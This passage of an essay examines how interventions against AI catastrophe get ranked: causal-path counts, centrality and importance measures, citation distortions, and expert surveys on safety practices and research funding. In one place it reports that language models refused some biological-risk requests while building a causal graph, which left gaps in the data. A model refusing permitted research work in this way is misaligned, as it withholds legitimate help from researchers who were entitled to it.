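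The essay also says the five events may not be independent. If nobody can persuade major governments to ban AGI research, it is probably also harder to persuade the researchers to stop. The essay treats a correlation like this as a clue to a deeper cause, perhaps a funder who pays for several groups' work. If the published papers don't mention that funder, an intervention aimed at the funder has a path count of zero. The essay doesn't offer a better way to rank interventions, and says its perspective "doesn't help much with prioritization".

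Safeguards can also share a cause of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that several safety checks may fail together if they rely on the same model or data source. Ten such checks may give little more protection than one.

Alternative causes are a particular problem with AI because some may be missing from the graph. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that fault trees work well for power stations, where engineers know the parts and how they connect, but can be insufficient for AI systems that fail in new ways. Blocking every published path may therefore leave much of the risk in place. People also adapt, and a criminal who can't get help from one company's model may try another.

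### Three ways to measure an event's importance

Network analysts and engineers have developed better measures than a simple count. Three of them are useful here, and each answers a different question.

**Betweenness centrality** tells us which events are bottlenecks in the diagram. For an event v, the analyst takes every pair of other events s and t, finds the shortest paths from s to t, and works out what fraction of them pass through v. The betweenness of v is the sum of these fractions:

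betweenness of v = Σ [σₛₜ(v) ÷ σₛₜ]

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. Betweenness, like a path count, uses no probabilities, but it leaves out longer routes and includes paths that don't end in catastrophe.

Simulations suggest that betweenness is a poor guide to which events have the most influence. In *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, Dablander and Hinne (2019) generated random causal networks of 10 to 50 nodes, so they knew how strongly each node affected the others. They simulated 5,000 observations from each network, estimated a second network from the data, and ranked its nodes by five centrality measures. For betweenness and most of the other measures, the average rank correlation with the true effects was only 0.3 to 0.5, and it fell as the larger networks became denser,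 sometimes below zero. In most cases, the most central node was no more likely than a random one to be the most influential. The exception was eigenvector centrality, which gives a node more credit for connections to other central nodes.

This result doesn't transfer directly to graphs drawn from papers, which have arrows from causes to effects. The estimated networks had no arrows, and Dablander and Hinne attribute much of the problem to this. But graphs drawn from papers still omit the strength of each effect, so there is little reason to expect the most central event in such a graph to be the most important.

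**Birnbaum importance** tells us how much difference an event makes to the expected harm. It compares the harm if the event certainly happens with the harm if it certainly doesn't:

Birnbaum importance of X = expected harm if X happens − expected harm if X does not happen

Birnbaum importance accounts for AND and OR gates. If a catastrophe has ten alternative causes (an OR gate) and nine are likely, the tenth has low importance because removing it would hardly change the probability of catastrophe. If the catastrophe requires ten conditions (an AND gate) and nine are likely, the tenth has high importance.

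In their slides for *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand say that an event's importance should depend on both its place in the fault tree and its probability. Birnbaum importance leaves out the event's probability, so an event can score highly even if it is very unlikely to happen, as explained in *Criticality Importance*, a guide to these measures by the software company PTC. Suppose one event has a 1% chance of happening and would add $10 billion to the expected harm, while another has a 50% chance and would add $1 billion. The first has ten times the Birnbaum importance, but preventing it would reduce expected harm by only $100 million, while preventing the second would reduce it by $500 million. The most an intervention against an event could achieve is the event's Birnbaum importance multiplied by its probability.

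**The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI)** tells us how much it would help to learn more about one uncertain quantity before choosing an intervention:

EVPPI = expected harm under the best choice now − expected harm if the decision-maker learns the quantity first

For example, a funder can prevent harm X or harm Y, but not both. Y would cost $30 billion. X would cost either $10 billion or $60 billion, with equal probability, for an average of $35 billion. Knowing only this, the funder should prevent X, leaving $30 billion in harm. If the funder could learn the size of X first, they would prevent Y when X was small, leaving $10 billion, and prevent X when it was large, leaving $30 billion. The expected harm would drop to $20 billion, so the EVPPI of X is $10 billion.

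If X would instead cost between $34 billion and $36 billion, the funder should prevent it whatever the exact figure, so the EVPPI is zero. An event can therefore be very important and still not worth further study. EVPPI is a good guide for choosing which tests to run on AI models, but it shouldn't be used to decide which dangers to prevent.

### One graph ranked three ways

In April 2026, Marx applied all three measures to the same machine-extracted graph as a weekend hackathon project. The graph came from a single policy report on biodefence, and only a handful of the graph's starting points concern AI. A language model turned the report into short causal chains, each with a source, one to five intermediate events and a harmful outcome. A program then merged similar events.

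Betweenness can be calculated from the graph alone, but the other two measures also require probabilities and harms. A language model gave low, middle and high estimates of how likely each event was once one of its causes had occurred. It also estimated the damage from each outcome in dollars. The program then simulated 1,000 possible histories and calculated the expected harm.

The paper reports no statistic for agreement between the rankings, but its charts list the top intermediate events on each measure. The top tens for Birnbaum importance and EVPPI share five events. The top ten for betweenness shares three with Birnbaum importance and two with EVPPI, and only one event is in all three. Each pair overlaps more than chance would predict, since two random sets of ten from more than 100 events would share fewer than one on average. But five of the ten events with the highest betweenness,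 including the top two, are outside the top 50 for Birnbaum importance.

Even Birnbaum importance and EVPPI, which use the same estimates, agree only loosely. Kendall's τ is about 0.18 for the 20 events that appear in both charts, though this figure is rough because it leaves out events that appear in only one. Some disagreement is expected, since the measures answer different questions. The event with the highest Birnbaum importance is only 13th by EVPPI, which would make sense if it is clearly worth preventing whatever further research finds. The low overlap with betweenness is more worrying for path counts, because betweenness is the only one of the three that relies on structure alone, as path counts do.

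The Birnbaum ranking is not reliable enough to treat as correct, however. Its probabilities and harms are estimates from a cheap language model that Marx asked only once. The same model proposed and checked the mergers, and in a test on 100 pairs it accepted 74% of the valid mergers and 16% of the invalid ones. Betweenness rose as the program merged more events, so the ranking may depend on when merging stops, and Marx found no clear rule for when to stop. The language models also refused some requests about biological risks, which may have left gaps in the graph. Marx advises against basing decisions on the paper's rankings.

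A less obvious limitation is that the graph can't represent a danger that needs two separate conditions at once. The model uses the probability of an event given that *any* of its causes is active, so every event with several causes is an OR gate. Birnbaum importance can normally distinguish necessary causes from alternative ones, but here it is calculated only from single chains of events. None of the three rankings includes the cost of preventing an event, so they can't rank interventions by cost-effectiveness either.

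### What a count is good for

When engineers have no probabilities, they count the combinations of working and failed parts in which a given part decides whether the system works, which is more useful than counting paths. *A Hierarchy of Importance Indices* (Hwang, 2005) surveys measures based on which combinations of parts make a system work or fail. Birnbaum importance reduces to this count if every part has a 50% chance of working.

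Suppose a catastrophe requires event X and at least one of four other events. Each of the five events has a single path to the top of the fault tree, so a path count ranks them equally. But X determines whether the catastrophe happens in 15 of the 16 possible combinations of the other events, all except the one in which none of the four happens. Each of the four is decisive in only one of 16 combinations, when X happens and the other three don't. Counting these combinations requires no more data than counting paths, provided each gate is labeled AND or OR. The count still assumes equal probabilities, and Hwang recommends prioritizing the more important parts only "if everything else is equal".

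The next improvement would be to weight each path by its strength. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* does this for the causes of depressive symptoms in girls and women, multiplying the strengths of the arrows along each path to find the ten strongest paths. Researchers can estimate those strengths from data, whereas the strengths for AI catastrophe would mostly be uncertain expert judgements. But even crude weights would stop 12 very unlikely paths from outranking two likely ones.

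Path counts are easiest to defend when comparing similar interventions against the same scenario. For example, two monitoring tools might cost about the same and work about equally well, but one covers eight distinct routes to a cyberattack and the other covers three. The first is probably better, because the scenario's probability is the same for both and the other conditions nearly hold.

A path count can also help find omissions, particularly if the compiler counts the interventions on each path as well as the paths for each intervention. A plausible path with no interventions on it is a gap worth investigating. Wisakanto and colleagues want risk assessors to search systematically for dangers instead of selecting from "commonly cited hazards", and a graph can help by showing the known routes in one place. They also start from a list of AI capabilities and work out what harm each could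 do, which may reveal dangers missing from the graph.

A funder with hundreds of ideas and no estimates can reasonably use the graph to make a first list. It should keep ideas that appear on few paths on that list until someone has estimated their effect and cost. In the invented example, a shortlist of the two interventions with the most paths would leave out B, which removes more than twice as much risk as the other two combined.

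## How does citation volume distort each kind of ranking?

An intervention can have a path count of twelve because things can go wrong in twelve ways, or because many writers have described the same way. Citation volume doesn't distinguish the two cases, partly because the term can mean how many papers discuss an intervention, how often those papers are cited, or how many papers repeat the same claim about it.

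Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 papers discuss audits and have 300 citations in total, while ten papers discuss a treaty and have 1,500. Audits rank first by number of papers, and the treaty ranks first by citations. Of the audit papers, 35 make the same claim, which 34 of them took from the other one, and the remaining five each make their own argument. Audits therefore have six independent origins, meaning sources that reached a claim through their own evidence or argument. If three of the treaty papers share a claim that two of them took from the third, and the other seven each make their own argument, the treaty has eight independent origins, more than audits have, with a quarter as many papers.

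### How volume gets into each method

Repetition raises a path count, even though a path that fifty papers describe should count only once. The compiler fails to merge some duplicates, and extraction software finds repeated claims more easily. At the accuracy reported for AI security papers, the software has a 28% chance of capturing a whole five-arrow path if one paper states each arrow. If its misses are independent, the chance rises to 77% with two papers per arrow and 94% with three. A well-known danger with three papers per arrow is therefore more than three times as likely to enter the graph as an equally real one that only one paper describes.

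Citations matter even earlier, when the compiler chooses which papers to include. One shortcut is to start with a few hundred known papers and add every paper that cites at least three of them. Arms control specialists who write about AI may cite none of the starting papers, in which case the graph omits their arguments.

In an expert survey, the organisers usually take the options from the literature, so an idea that nobody has written about doesn't appear on the questionnaire. They may also find their experts through well-known papers, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The experts' opinions then come partly from what they have read, and many of them have read the same things. Averaging their answers removes individual errors but not shared ones. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a survey of n experts is worth only

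n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 4.6. With 500 experts it is still just under 5. A shared error changes the order only if it favours particular options, but a famous paper about one intervention could easily have that effect.

Citation volume can distort cost-effectiveness models through their inputs. Suppose a much-cited paper estimates that evaluations catch 60% of dangerous AI models, and five modellers use this figure. All five will find evaluations good value, but only because they share the same estimate. If the true figure is 20%, every model will make evaluations look three times as good as they are, while interventions that don't depend on the figure will be unaffected. A similar problem arises when people cite a model's conclusions. Impatient_Longtermist's case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars rests on Jones's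 model, so any error in the model carries over, and the two are not independent support.

### What citations are evidence of

Repetition can pass for evidence, as a case from medicine shows. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in the disease inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that addressed the claim, linked by 675 citations about it. Only ten had experimental data on the claim. Four of those supported it, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it.

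Later writers mostly ignored the six. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. The bias was apparently against the findings and not the researchers, because two of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive four. One of those two was never cited again by its own authors, although they cited other experimental papers on the protein 104 times.

Greenberg also counted chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. By 2007, supportive citations outnumbered critical ones 636 to 21, or about 30 to 1, while supportive chains outnumbered critical ones 220,553 to 28, or almost 8,000 to 1. Chains multiply at heavily connected papers such as reviews, because each new paper that cites a review adds a chain for every route onward from it. One review was part of 63% of the chains, and four reviews by the same group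 were part of 95%, although none of them reported new data. In another case, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim when it had found no trace of the protein in three of its five patients. Over ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive chains.

The number of citation chains and the number of causal paths to catastrophe grow in the same way when many routes pass through one point, although a citation chain isn't a causal path. Greenberg found the same distortions in grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, and some proposals used them to justify requests for money.

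This was a single claim, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes a similar pattern among 51 follow-up studies. They cited one another heavily, but the paper that questioned whether the surgery works received only two citations. In both cases the critics picked a belief they already doubted. Misquotation seems to be a smaller problem than selective citation. According to *MyCites*, a proposal for flagging inaccurate citations, a check of 306 citations in ecology found that 7.2% didn't support the statement they were cited for at all.

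Replication studies give a broader test because they check whether a result holds when another team repeats the experiment. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations to 80 papers in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted them well, and the papers they thought least likely to replicate had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, though they can't test this.

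That finding has not held up well. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) reanalyzed the same data and found no relation between replication and citations in any of the three original fields. He objects that the original regression assumes the variance of citation counts equals their mean, when the mean is 438 and the variance is more than 500,000. This objection is weaker because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which allow for the extra variation.

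The difference in sample is probably more important. Raff found 139 papers in the data and couldn't work out why the original analysis had only 80. The numbers fit if Serra-Garcia and Gneezy kept only the papers on which experts had placed bets: 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, 18 from economics, and 41 of the 100 in the psychology project. When Raff ran the same kind of regression on all 139, using the same source of citation counts, the relation was close to zero. A result that depends on whether 59 psychology papers are in the sample isn't good evidence that citations favour unreliable work.

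Citation counts may favour reliable work in some fields. Raff found that reproducible papers had more citations in medicine and in machine learning. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 received an average of 3.4 more citations, or about 30% more. But Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used much more data, from 45,144 articles and 190 replication attempts in the behavioural and brain sciences. They found that citations were weak and inconsistent predictors of accurate statistics, strong evidence and successful replication, and that more-cited work sometimes did worse on these measures.

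Machine learning is the closest of these fields to AI safety, so Raff's positive result there deserves some weight. However, he chose many of the papers out of personal interest, and a method can be reproducible without preventing any catastrophe. The safest reading for someone compiling a ranking is that one more citation is hardly any evidence that a claim is true.

Modellers should be particularly careful with effect sizes from famous papers. In the three replication projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used, effects were about 75% as large as the originals in successful replications and close to zero in failed ones. About 62% of the *Nature* and *Science* papers replicated. On these figures, the true effect averages a little under half the published one (0.62 × 0.75). Most estimates of what reduces AI risk don't come from experiments, so they may well need a larger discount.

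### Why agreement improves for large groups of papers

The evidence that a single article's citation count matches expert judgement of its quality is weak or inconsistent, according to Dougherty and Horne. This is partly because experts disagree with each other too much for any measure to match their judgements closely. In one test at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, two panels reviewed the same submissions, and about 60% of acceptance decisions seemed to be arbitrary, compared with the 78% expected from pure chance.

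Citations can match quality much more closely for large groups of papers, such as everything a university department publishes, because luck averages out. Suppose citations have a correlation of 0.3 with quality for single papers, and differences between groups account for a tenth of the variation in quality. If the other influences on citations are independent for each paper, the correlation between group averages rises to about 0.72 for groups of 100 papers. But if a tenth of the variation in those other influences is also shared within groups, the correlation stays at 0.3 at any group size.

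A ranking of interventions compares topics, and papers on the same topic share many influences on their citation counts. Dougherty and Horne note that papers on "hot" subjects get more citations, as do researchers who already have many. The sociologist Robert Merton named the second tendency the Matthew effect in 1968. Adding up citations to thousands of papers on a fashionable intervention therefore reduces random variation but does not remove the effect of its popularity.

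Criticism reduces a paper's citations slowly, if at all. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by an average of 14% over 14 years. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change, and only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) found that critical comments in the *American Economic Review* attracted few citations and didn't reduce those of the original papers. Claims about AI catastrophe can rarely fail as clearly as the psychology papers did, because nobody can run the experiment.

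### What the AI safety literature contains

Whether AI safety looks mainly theoretical or mainly practical depends on which kinds of publication someone counts. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, draws on 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints, among other sources. Theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in preprints. The largest of the paper's five clusters, on conceptual foundations, had 988 items, and one author wrote or co-wrote 154 of them. The smallest, on AI governance, had 383.

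In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) left out the forums and reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as training data with wrong labels. This partly reflects how they searched. Their query combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which fits a paper on robust image classifiers better than one on export controls. They also followed citations from 11 papers they considered highly influential, which brought in work connected to those papers.

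A year later, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,770 AI ethics papers from two conferences. In the safety papers, the most common mitigations were methods for making models robust to unfamiliar inputs and attacks. Monitoring, evaluation and interpretability were also prominent. Ethics papers focused most on fairness, followed by governance and accountability. They often involved the people a system affects in designing or testing it, which safety papers almost never did.

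The 2026 comparison describes its robustness result as in line with the earlier review. But its 1,780 papers include the 383 from that review, more than a fifth of the total, so the two results aren't independent. The choice of categories also affects the rankings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted safety mitigations into eight categories, none for laws, treaties or advocacy. The closest, safe deployment engineering, includes governance frameworks and standards for systems in use.

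Much robustness research aims to make AI reliable in ordinary use. Some of it may help prevent a catastrophe, but ranking interventions by the number of safety papers would put robustness first without any evidence about catastrophic risk.

The wider literature on global catastrophes has a similar problem. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues analysed 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, listed in the OpenAlex database in July 2024. AI received the most attention, with climate change close behind. This could mean researchers consider AI the greatest danger, but Jehn and colleagues also point out that many of the field's early scholars were particularly interested in it. Most of the research comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, and a small set of authors wrote many of the articles. Attention also follows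 events. In 2020, the number of new papers rose for pandemics and fell or stayed the same for every other subject.

Some interventions have few citations because the people who work on them have little reason to publish. A campaigner who persuades a minister to support a law may leave only a briefing note. Diplomats usually keep negotiations confidential, and an engineer who closes a security hole at an AI company has good reason not to describe it. Academics need papers and citations for promotion, so an intervention suited to academics will build up a literature much faster than an equally effective one suited to diplomats.

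### Crowded areas

Popularity reduces the marginal impact of work in an area, even when the existing work is excellent. If returns are roughly logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours suggests, an area with ten times as much work as an equally promising one has about a tenth of the marginal value.

An advocate of popular areas can reply that they are popular because they are promising. This is a good reply, but it only works if researchers respond too weakly to promise. With logarithmic returns,

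marginal value = promise ÷ work already done

where promise is the benefit of each doubling, up to a constant. If work is exactly proportional to promise, marginal value is the same everywhere and volume is no guide to where the next researcher should go. If fashion pulls people away from that balance, the areas with too many of them have the lowest marginal value, so a ranking by volume is worse than useless. But if an area that is ten times as promising attracts only three times the work, its marginal value is still more than three times as high, and following the crowd is sensible. Nobody has measured which of these describes AI safety.

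The formula can also fail in very new areas. The first few researchers may have to build tools and train others before anyone makes much progress, so the tenth person may achieve more than the first. An area could be empty for that reason or because it is hopeless.

The number of papers on an intervention is a poor measure of how crowded the field is. Companies can spend a great deal on information security and publish little about it, so someone who judged by paper counts would class it as neglected. Spending and staff numbers are better measures where they are available.

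### Corrections, and what they leave unfixed

The most useful correction is to count independent origins instead of papers. Suppose ten papers compare two interventions, monitoring and a treaty. Seven favour monitoring, but six of these took the claim from the seventh. The other three each make their own case for the treaty. Monitoring leads by seven to three when we count papers, but the treaty leads by three to one when we count independent origins. Greenberg's case changes in a similar way, because the supportive experiments all came from one laboratory, which had also published conflicting results, while at least three other laboratories had found evidence against the claim.

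Tracing an idea to its origins takes a lot of reading, because a writer may repeat it from a conversation or a well-known book without citing anything. Independence is also a matter of degree. If six papers repeat a calculation, one of them might have checked it first, and that check should count as some independent support. The number of origins also doesn't measure their quality, since one careful study can be worth more than three weak arguments.

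Jehn and colleagues used a milder version when they grouped documents by shared references, dividing the strength of each link by the number of times the whole set cited that reference. Two documents that both cite a widely cited book therefore count as less similar than two that share a rarely cited report. A compiler could weight repeated claims in the same way, though this would penalise a claim that many people repeat because it is correct.

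Adjusting for age and field makes citation counts fairer to new work and small subjects. The usual method divides a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. For example, a hypothetical robustness paper from 2016 with 300 citations, where the average is 150, scores 2. A hypothetical governance paper from 2025 with 12 citations, where the average is 4, scores 3 and so ranks higher.

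Averages can mislead because a few papers collect many of the citations. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of psychology articles get five or fewer citations within three years, and only 1.3% get more than 50. Comparing each paper's percentile within its field and year partly avoids this problem. But this adjustment gives the typical paper in every field about the same score, so it can't show whether robustness or governance does more to prevent catastrophe. The scores also depend on how the ranking's compiler divides papers into fields.

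A cap limits one group's influence on the result. Suppose a single laboratory wrote 12 of the 20 papers on a subject, and no group may have more than 25% of the total weight. The other eight papers keep a weight of 1 each, and the laboratory's 12 share a weight of 2.67, or 0.22 each. This would stop a few prolific authors from deciding the ranking, but it gives 12 original ideas from one laboratory the same weight as 12 restatements of one idea. It also doesn't limit the combined weight of groups that work at different institutions but share a funder or a school of thought.

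An easier check is to remove one paper at a time and see whether the order changes. In Greenberg's network, removing a single review would have eliminated 63% of the supportive chains, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the total. A stable order is less informative, because if a hundred papers repeat the same mistake, removing one won't change the ranking.

Surveys and cost-effectiveness models need similar checks. Survey organisers can ask respondents which work most influenced their answers, then compare the answers of people who relied on different sources. Modellers can record the source of each input and change all inputs from the same source together. If five models share an estimate for evaluations, cutting it by two thirds in all of them will show how much their agreement depended on it.

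Reweighting papers can't correct for the omission of interventions that nobody wrote about. A negotiation with no published account, for example, still gets a weight of zero. To include it, the compiler has to interview the people involved and add it to the list by hand.

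## Does funding research come first, and under which methods?

None of the surveys and cost-effectiveness models described so far ranks research funding first, mostly because hardly any of them included it. Research funding here means money for AI safety research in any area. It does come first in one count of causal paths, but path counting tends to rank it highly whether or not it prevents much harm.

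### Where research funding appears

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues can't show whether funding research ranks first, because all 105 of its options are areas of research. Its tractability question takes $10 million of research spending as given, so respondents judged only what the money would achieve in each area. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to begin with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and test environments for groups of agents. This advice helps funders divide a research budget, but it isn't evidence that money is better spent on evaluations than on a licensing law.

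Two surveys of company practices come closer. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. One statement was that a significant fraction of employees should work on safety and alignment instead of capabilities. It averaged 1.69 on a scale from −2 to 2, tying for 11th with internal review of research before publication. Risk assessment before deployment came first, with 1.90.

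The rank of funding research depends on how we summarise the same answers. Nobody disagreed with the statement, so it ties for first with six others when ranked by lack of opposition. It comes 14th when ranked by the share who strongly agreed (73%). Its average is only about one standard error from the 1.80 average for third-party model audits, so chance could easily explain the gap.

A company moving its own staff to safety work is also different from a foundation funding a university group. Respondents to this survey suggested 50 further practices, none of which was to fund research outside the company.

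*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* included a similar measure, devoting a significant fraction of staff and computing power to safety, but it was not among the eight priority measures. In their comments, experts worried that companies could game it, because safety work is hard to distinguish from capabilities work. Some respondents also proposed a government-run safety research organisation that AI companies would pay for, and a tax on technology companies to fund outside safety work. Both proposals would fund research, but nobody rated them.

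The cost-effectiveness models mostly avoid the comparison too. Jones considers how much to spend in total and compares no interventions.

| Source | Nearest option to research funding | Its place |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | None, since every option is a research area | Cannot answer |
| Schuett and colleagues | Significant fraction of staff on safety | Joint 11th of 50 |
| Uuk and colleagues | Significant fraction of staff and computing power on safety | Outside the top eight of 27 |
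| *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* | Technical safety research | Priced only against benchmarks |
| *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* | Ways of producing research | Compared only with each other |
| Path count from Barrett and Baum's model | Encouraging safety research | First of five |

In the table, the research option ranks first only when arrows are counted in Barrett and Baum's diagram, which they did not intend as a ranking. The option covers more than funding. Barrett and Baum include open-source platforms for safe development and norms of responsibility among researchers, and they point out that people can encourage research informally, without any institution. Some of the 30 paths may therefore need very little money.

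### Why literature counts favour it

Researchers tend to end their papers by asking for more research, as O'Brien and colleagues, Schuett and colleagues, Uuk and colleagues, Saeri and colleagues, and Barrett and Baum all do. Uuk and colleagues want data on incident rates and costs, Saeri and colleagues want to match measures to the risks they address, and Barrett and Baum want numbers for their model. Software that extracts causal claims could easily turn each request into an arrow from research to lower risk. But the requests are for different studies, and none compares the value of research with that of a law or a treaty.

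Researchers also stand to gain if research ranks first. Barrett and Baum conclude that the whole study of catastrophe from superintelligence should be a research priority, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute partly funded their work. They may well be right, but a recommendation for research is less persuasive from five teams of researchers than it would be from five teams of diplomats.

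The other reason is that funding comes before the techniques it pays for, so every path from those techniques is also a path from funding. The table below adds a $10 million research programme to A, B and C from the earlier invented example. The programme has a 20% chance of making both A and C possible, so its expected reduction in risk is 20% × (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.1 percentage points.

| Option | Paths | Points removed | Points per $10 million |
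|---|---|---|---|
| Research that enables A and C | 17 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Funding research ranks first by path count but last per dollar. Multiplying the inherited paths by the chance of success would give it 3.4 paths and put it third.

A broader research programme that would also enable B can deserve first place. Its success would remove 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.7 points, so its expected reduction per dollar is greater than C's if its chance of success is above 0.6 ÷ 1.7, or about 35%. The path count is 19 whether that chance is 1% or 90%, so it can't help a funder decide whether the chance is high enough.

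The 35% figure assumes that somebody else pays to deploy A, B and C, which costs $55 million. If the research funder has to pay for that as well whenever the research succeeds, and p is the chance of success, the reduction per $10 million is

17p ÷ (10 + 55p)

Even if success is certain, this is only 0.26 points, less than B or C. The research ranks first only if companies or governments pay.

Putting research and C on the same list is also questionable. If C doesn't exist until the research succeeds, nobody can buy it today, so the funder's alternatives are whatever already works. A programme that ranks last in the table could then be the best option available. If C already exists, the research doesn't enable it and shouldn't be credited with C's paths.

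The inheritance also has no obvious stopping point. The researchers need electricity, so paying their electricity bill inherits all 17 paths too. A compiler can avoid this by crediting an upstream intervention only with how much more likely a technique becomes because of the extra money. For electricity, that is usually close to zero, because someone would have paid the bill anyway. The same may be true of research that companies would fund themselves.

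### How its place moves with the method

Barrett and Baum's diagram can show how easily the top ranking changes with the counting rule. The table applies different rules to the diagram and compares the first-place intervention, encouraging safety research, with the runner-up, review boards for risky research. "Takeoff" is the period in which an AI improves itself, perhaps very quickly.

| Counting rule | Safety research | Review boards |
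|---|---|---|
| Count every path | 30 | 10 |
| Leave out catch-all events such as "other failure" | 16 | 7 |
| Leave out catch-alls and failures during takeoff | 8 | 7 |
| Treat each kind of attempt at safe goals as one event | 3 | 10 |
| Count only paths of at most four arrows | 0 | 8 |

Barrett and Baum suggest that encouraging research may do little about a flawed theory once takeoff has begun, because there may be no time to develop a better one. The third rule extends that doubt to every failure during takeoff, and research's lead almost disappears as a result.

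Path length makes the biggest difference. All 30 research paths have five arrows between the lowest event and the catastrophe, so a limit of four arrows removes them all. They are long and numerous because the diagram describes failed attempts at safe goals in more detail than most of the routes that review boards could block.

Removing duplicates corrects the ranking less than one might expect. In the invented example, research inherits every path of A and C, so it can't fall below either, however few paths remain. If A's 12 paths have two independent origins and C's five have four, research has six and still leads. Only an intervention that the research doesn't enable can overtake it, as review boards do in the fourth row of the table.

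It is more useful to ask for the origins of the arrows that funding adds. All 17 inherited paths depend on two claims, that the money would produce A and that it would produce C. If both claims come only from the programme's own grant application, the 17 paths share a single origin for the step that matters most to a funder.

The choice of documents can determine whether research funding appears at all. The MIT database compiled by Saeri and colleagues covers measures that organisations can implement, sorted into governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. A foundation's grant programme fits none of these well. Barrett and Baum, by contrast, drew on writing about superintelligence, in which giving an AI safe goals is a central unsolved problem. Research funding has a large lead in that literature but would hardly appear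 in a count of company guidance.

The marginal value of research funding depends partly on how much others already spend, and estimates of that spending are poor. Impatient_Longtermist put worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, but the Longterm Wiki's figures imply closer to $500 million if training models on human ratings counts as safety work.

How funding is split between research and other work may matter more than the total. The summary of Dickens's review for Rethink Priorities cites quick estimates that work putting safety ideas into practice, such as drafting laws and briefing politicians, gets less than 10% as much money as research. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does more good in this practical work unless doubling the research budget would achieve over ten times as much as doubling the practical budget.

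Dickens also cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, an advocate, that there are about three governance researchers for every governance advocate. By that estimate, doubling governance research would need to achieve only three times as much as doubling advocacy to be equally worthwhile. The two ratios differ partly because Green-Lowe counted people and left out technical research. Both favour giving additional funding to advocacy, but neither measures how much doubling either budget would achieve.

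**Time available.** Research that arrives after the catastrophe prevents nothing. For the broad programme that enables A, B and C, the break-even chance of success becomes

0.6 ÷ (1.7 × chance that the results arrive in time)

If there is an even chance that they arrive in time, the programme needs a 71% chance of success to beat C. If the chance of arriving in time is only 25%, it would need a 141% chance of success, which is impossible. Dickens cites forecasts of a 25–75% chance of transformative AI (AI that radically changes society) within five to ten years. A programme that needs a decade could therefore rank first or far lower, depending on which forecast we believe.

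### What the surveys and the MIT database have in common

Some categories match well enough to compare their places, though each source measures something different.

| Category | O'Brien and colleagues | Schuett and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | MIT database, by number of measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits | Six of the top ten | 2nd, joint 3rd and 5th | Audits in the top eight | 1st |
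| Monitoring | AI agents, 4th | Joint 6th | Filtering in the top eight | 4th |
| Incident reporting | Not an option | 10th | In the top eight | Outside the top five |
| Information security | Access to model weights, 44th | Intelligence-agency standard, 25th | Outside the top eight | 9th |
| Alignment | No single match | Joint 6th | No single match | 21st |
| Safety's share of resources | Not an option | Joint 11th | Outside the top eight | No clear match |

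Testing does well everywhere, and monitoring does fairly well. But even these rows group different proposals together. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents who favour cyber evaluations want research to improve the tests, whereas Schuett and colleagues' respondents want companies to run tests on their models. Someone could consistently think that existing tests are good enough to run and that improving them isn't worth another $10 million of research, or that they are so poor that research has to come first.

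The alignment row contains the widest disagreement. Experts strongly agreed that companies should use alignment techniques, yet alignment is one of the least frequent categories in the MIT database. Guidance for companies may rarely mention alignment because most organisations that deploy AI didn't build the model and can't change its goals.

The agreement on testing is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four sources are closely connected. Uuk and colleagues list Schuett and colleagues as a source for 15 of their 27 measures, including audits, risk assessments and incident reporting. Noemi Dreksler worked on both surveys, and the MIT database draws on both. The staffing measure has an even narrower basis, because Uuk and colleagues cite only Schuett and colleagues for it. The two surveys therefore asked about the same idea, and its middling result in both is weak evidence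 about research funding.

### Research or advocacy

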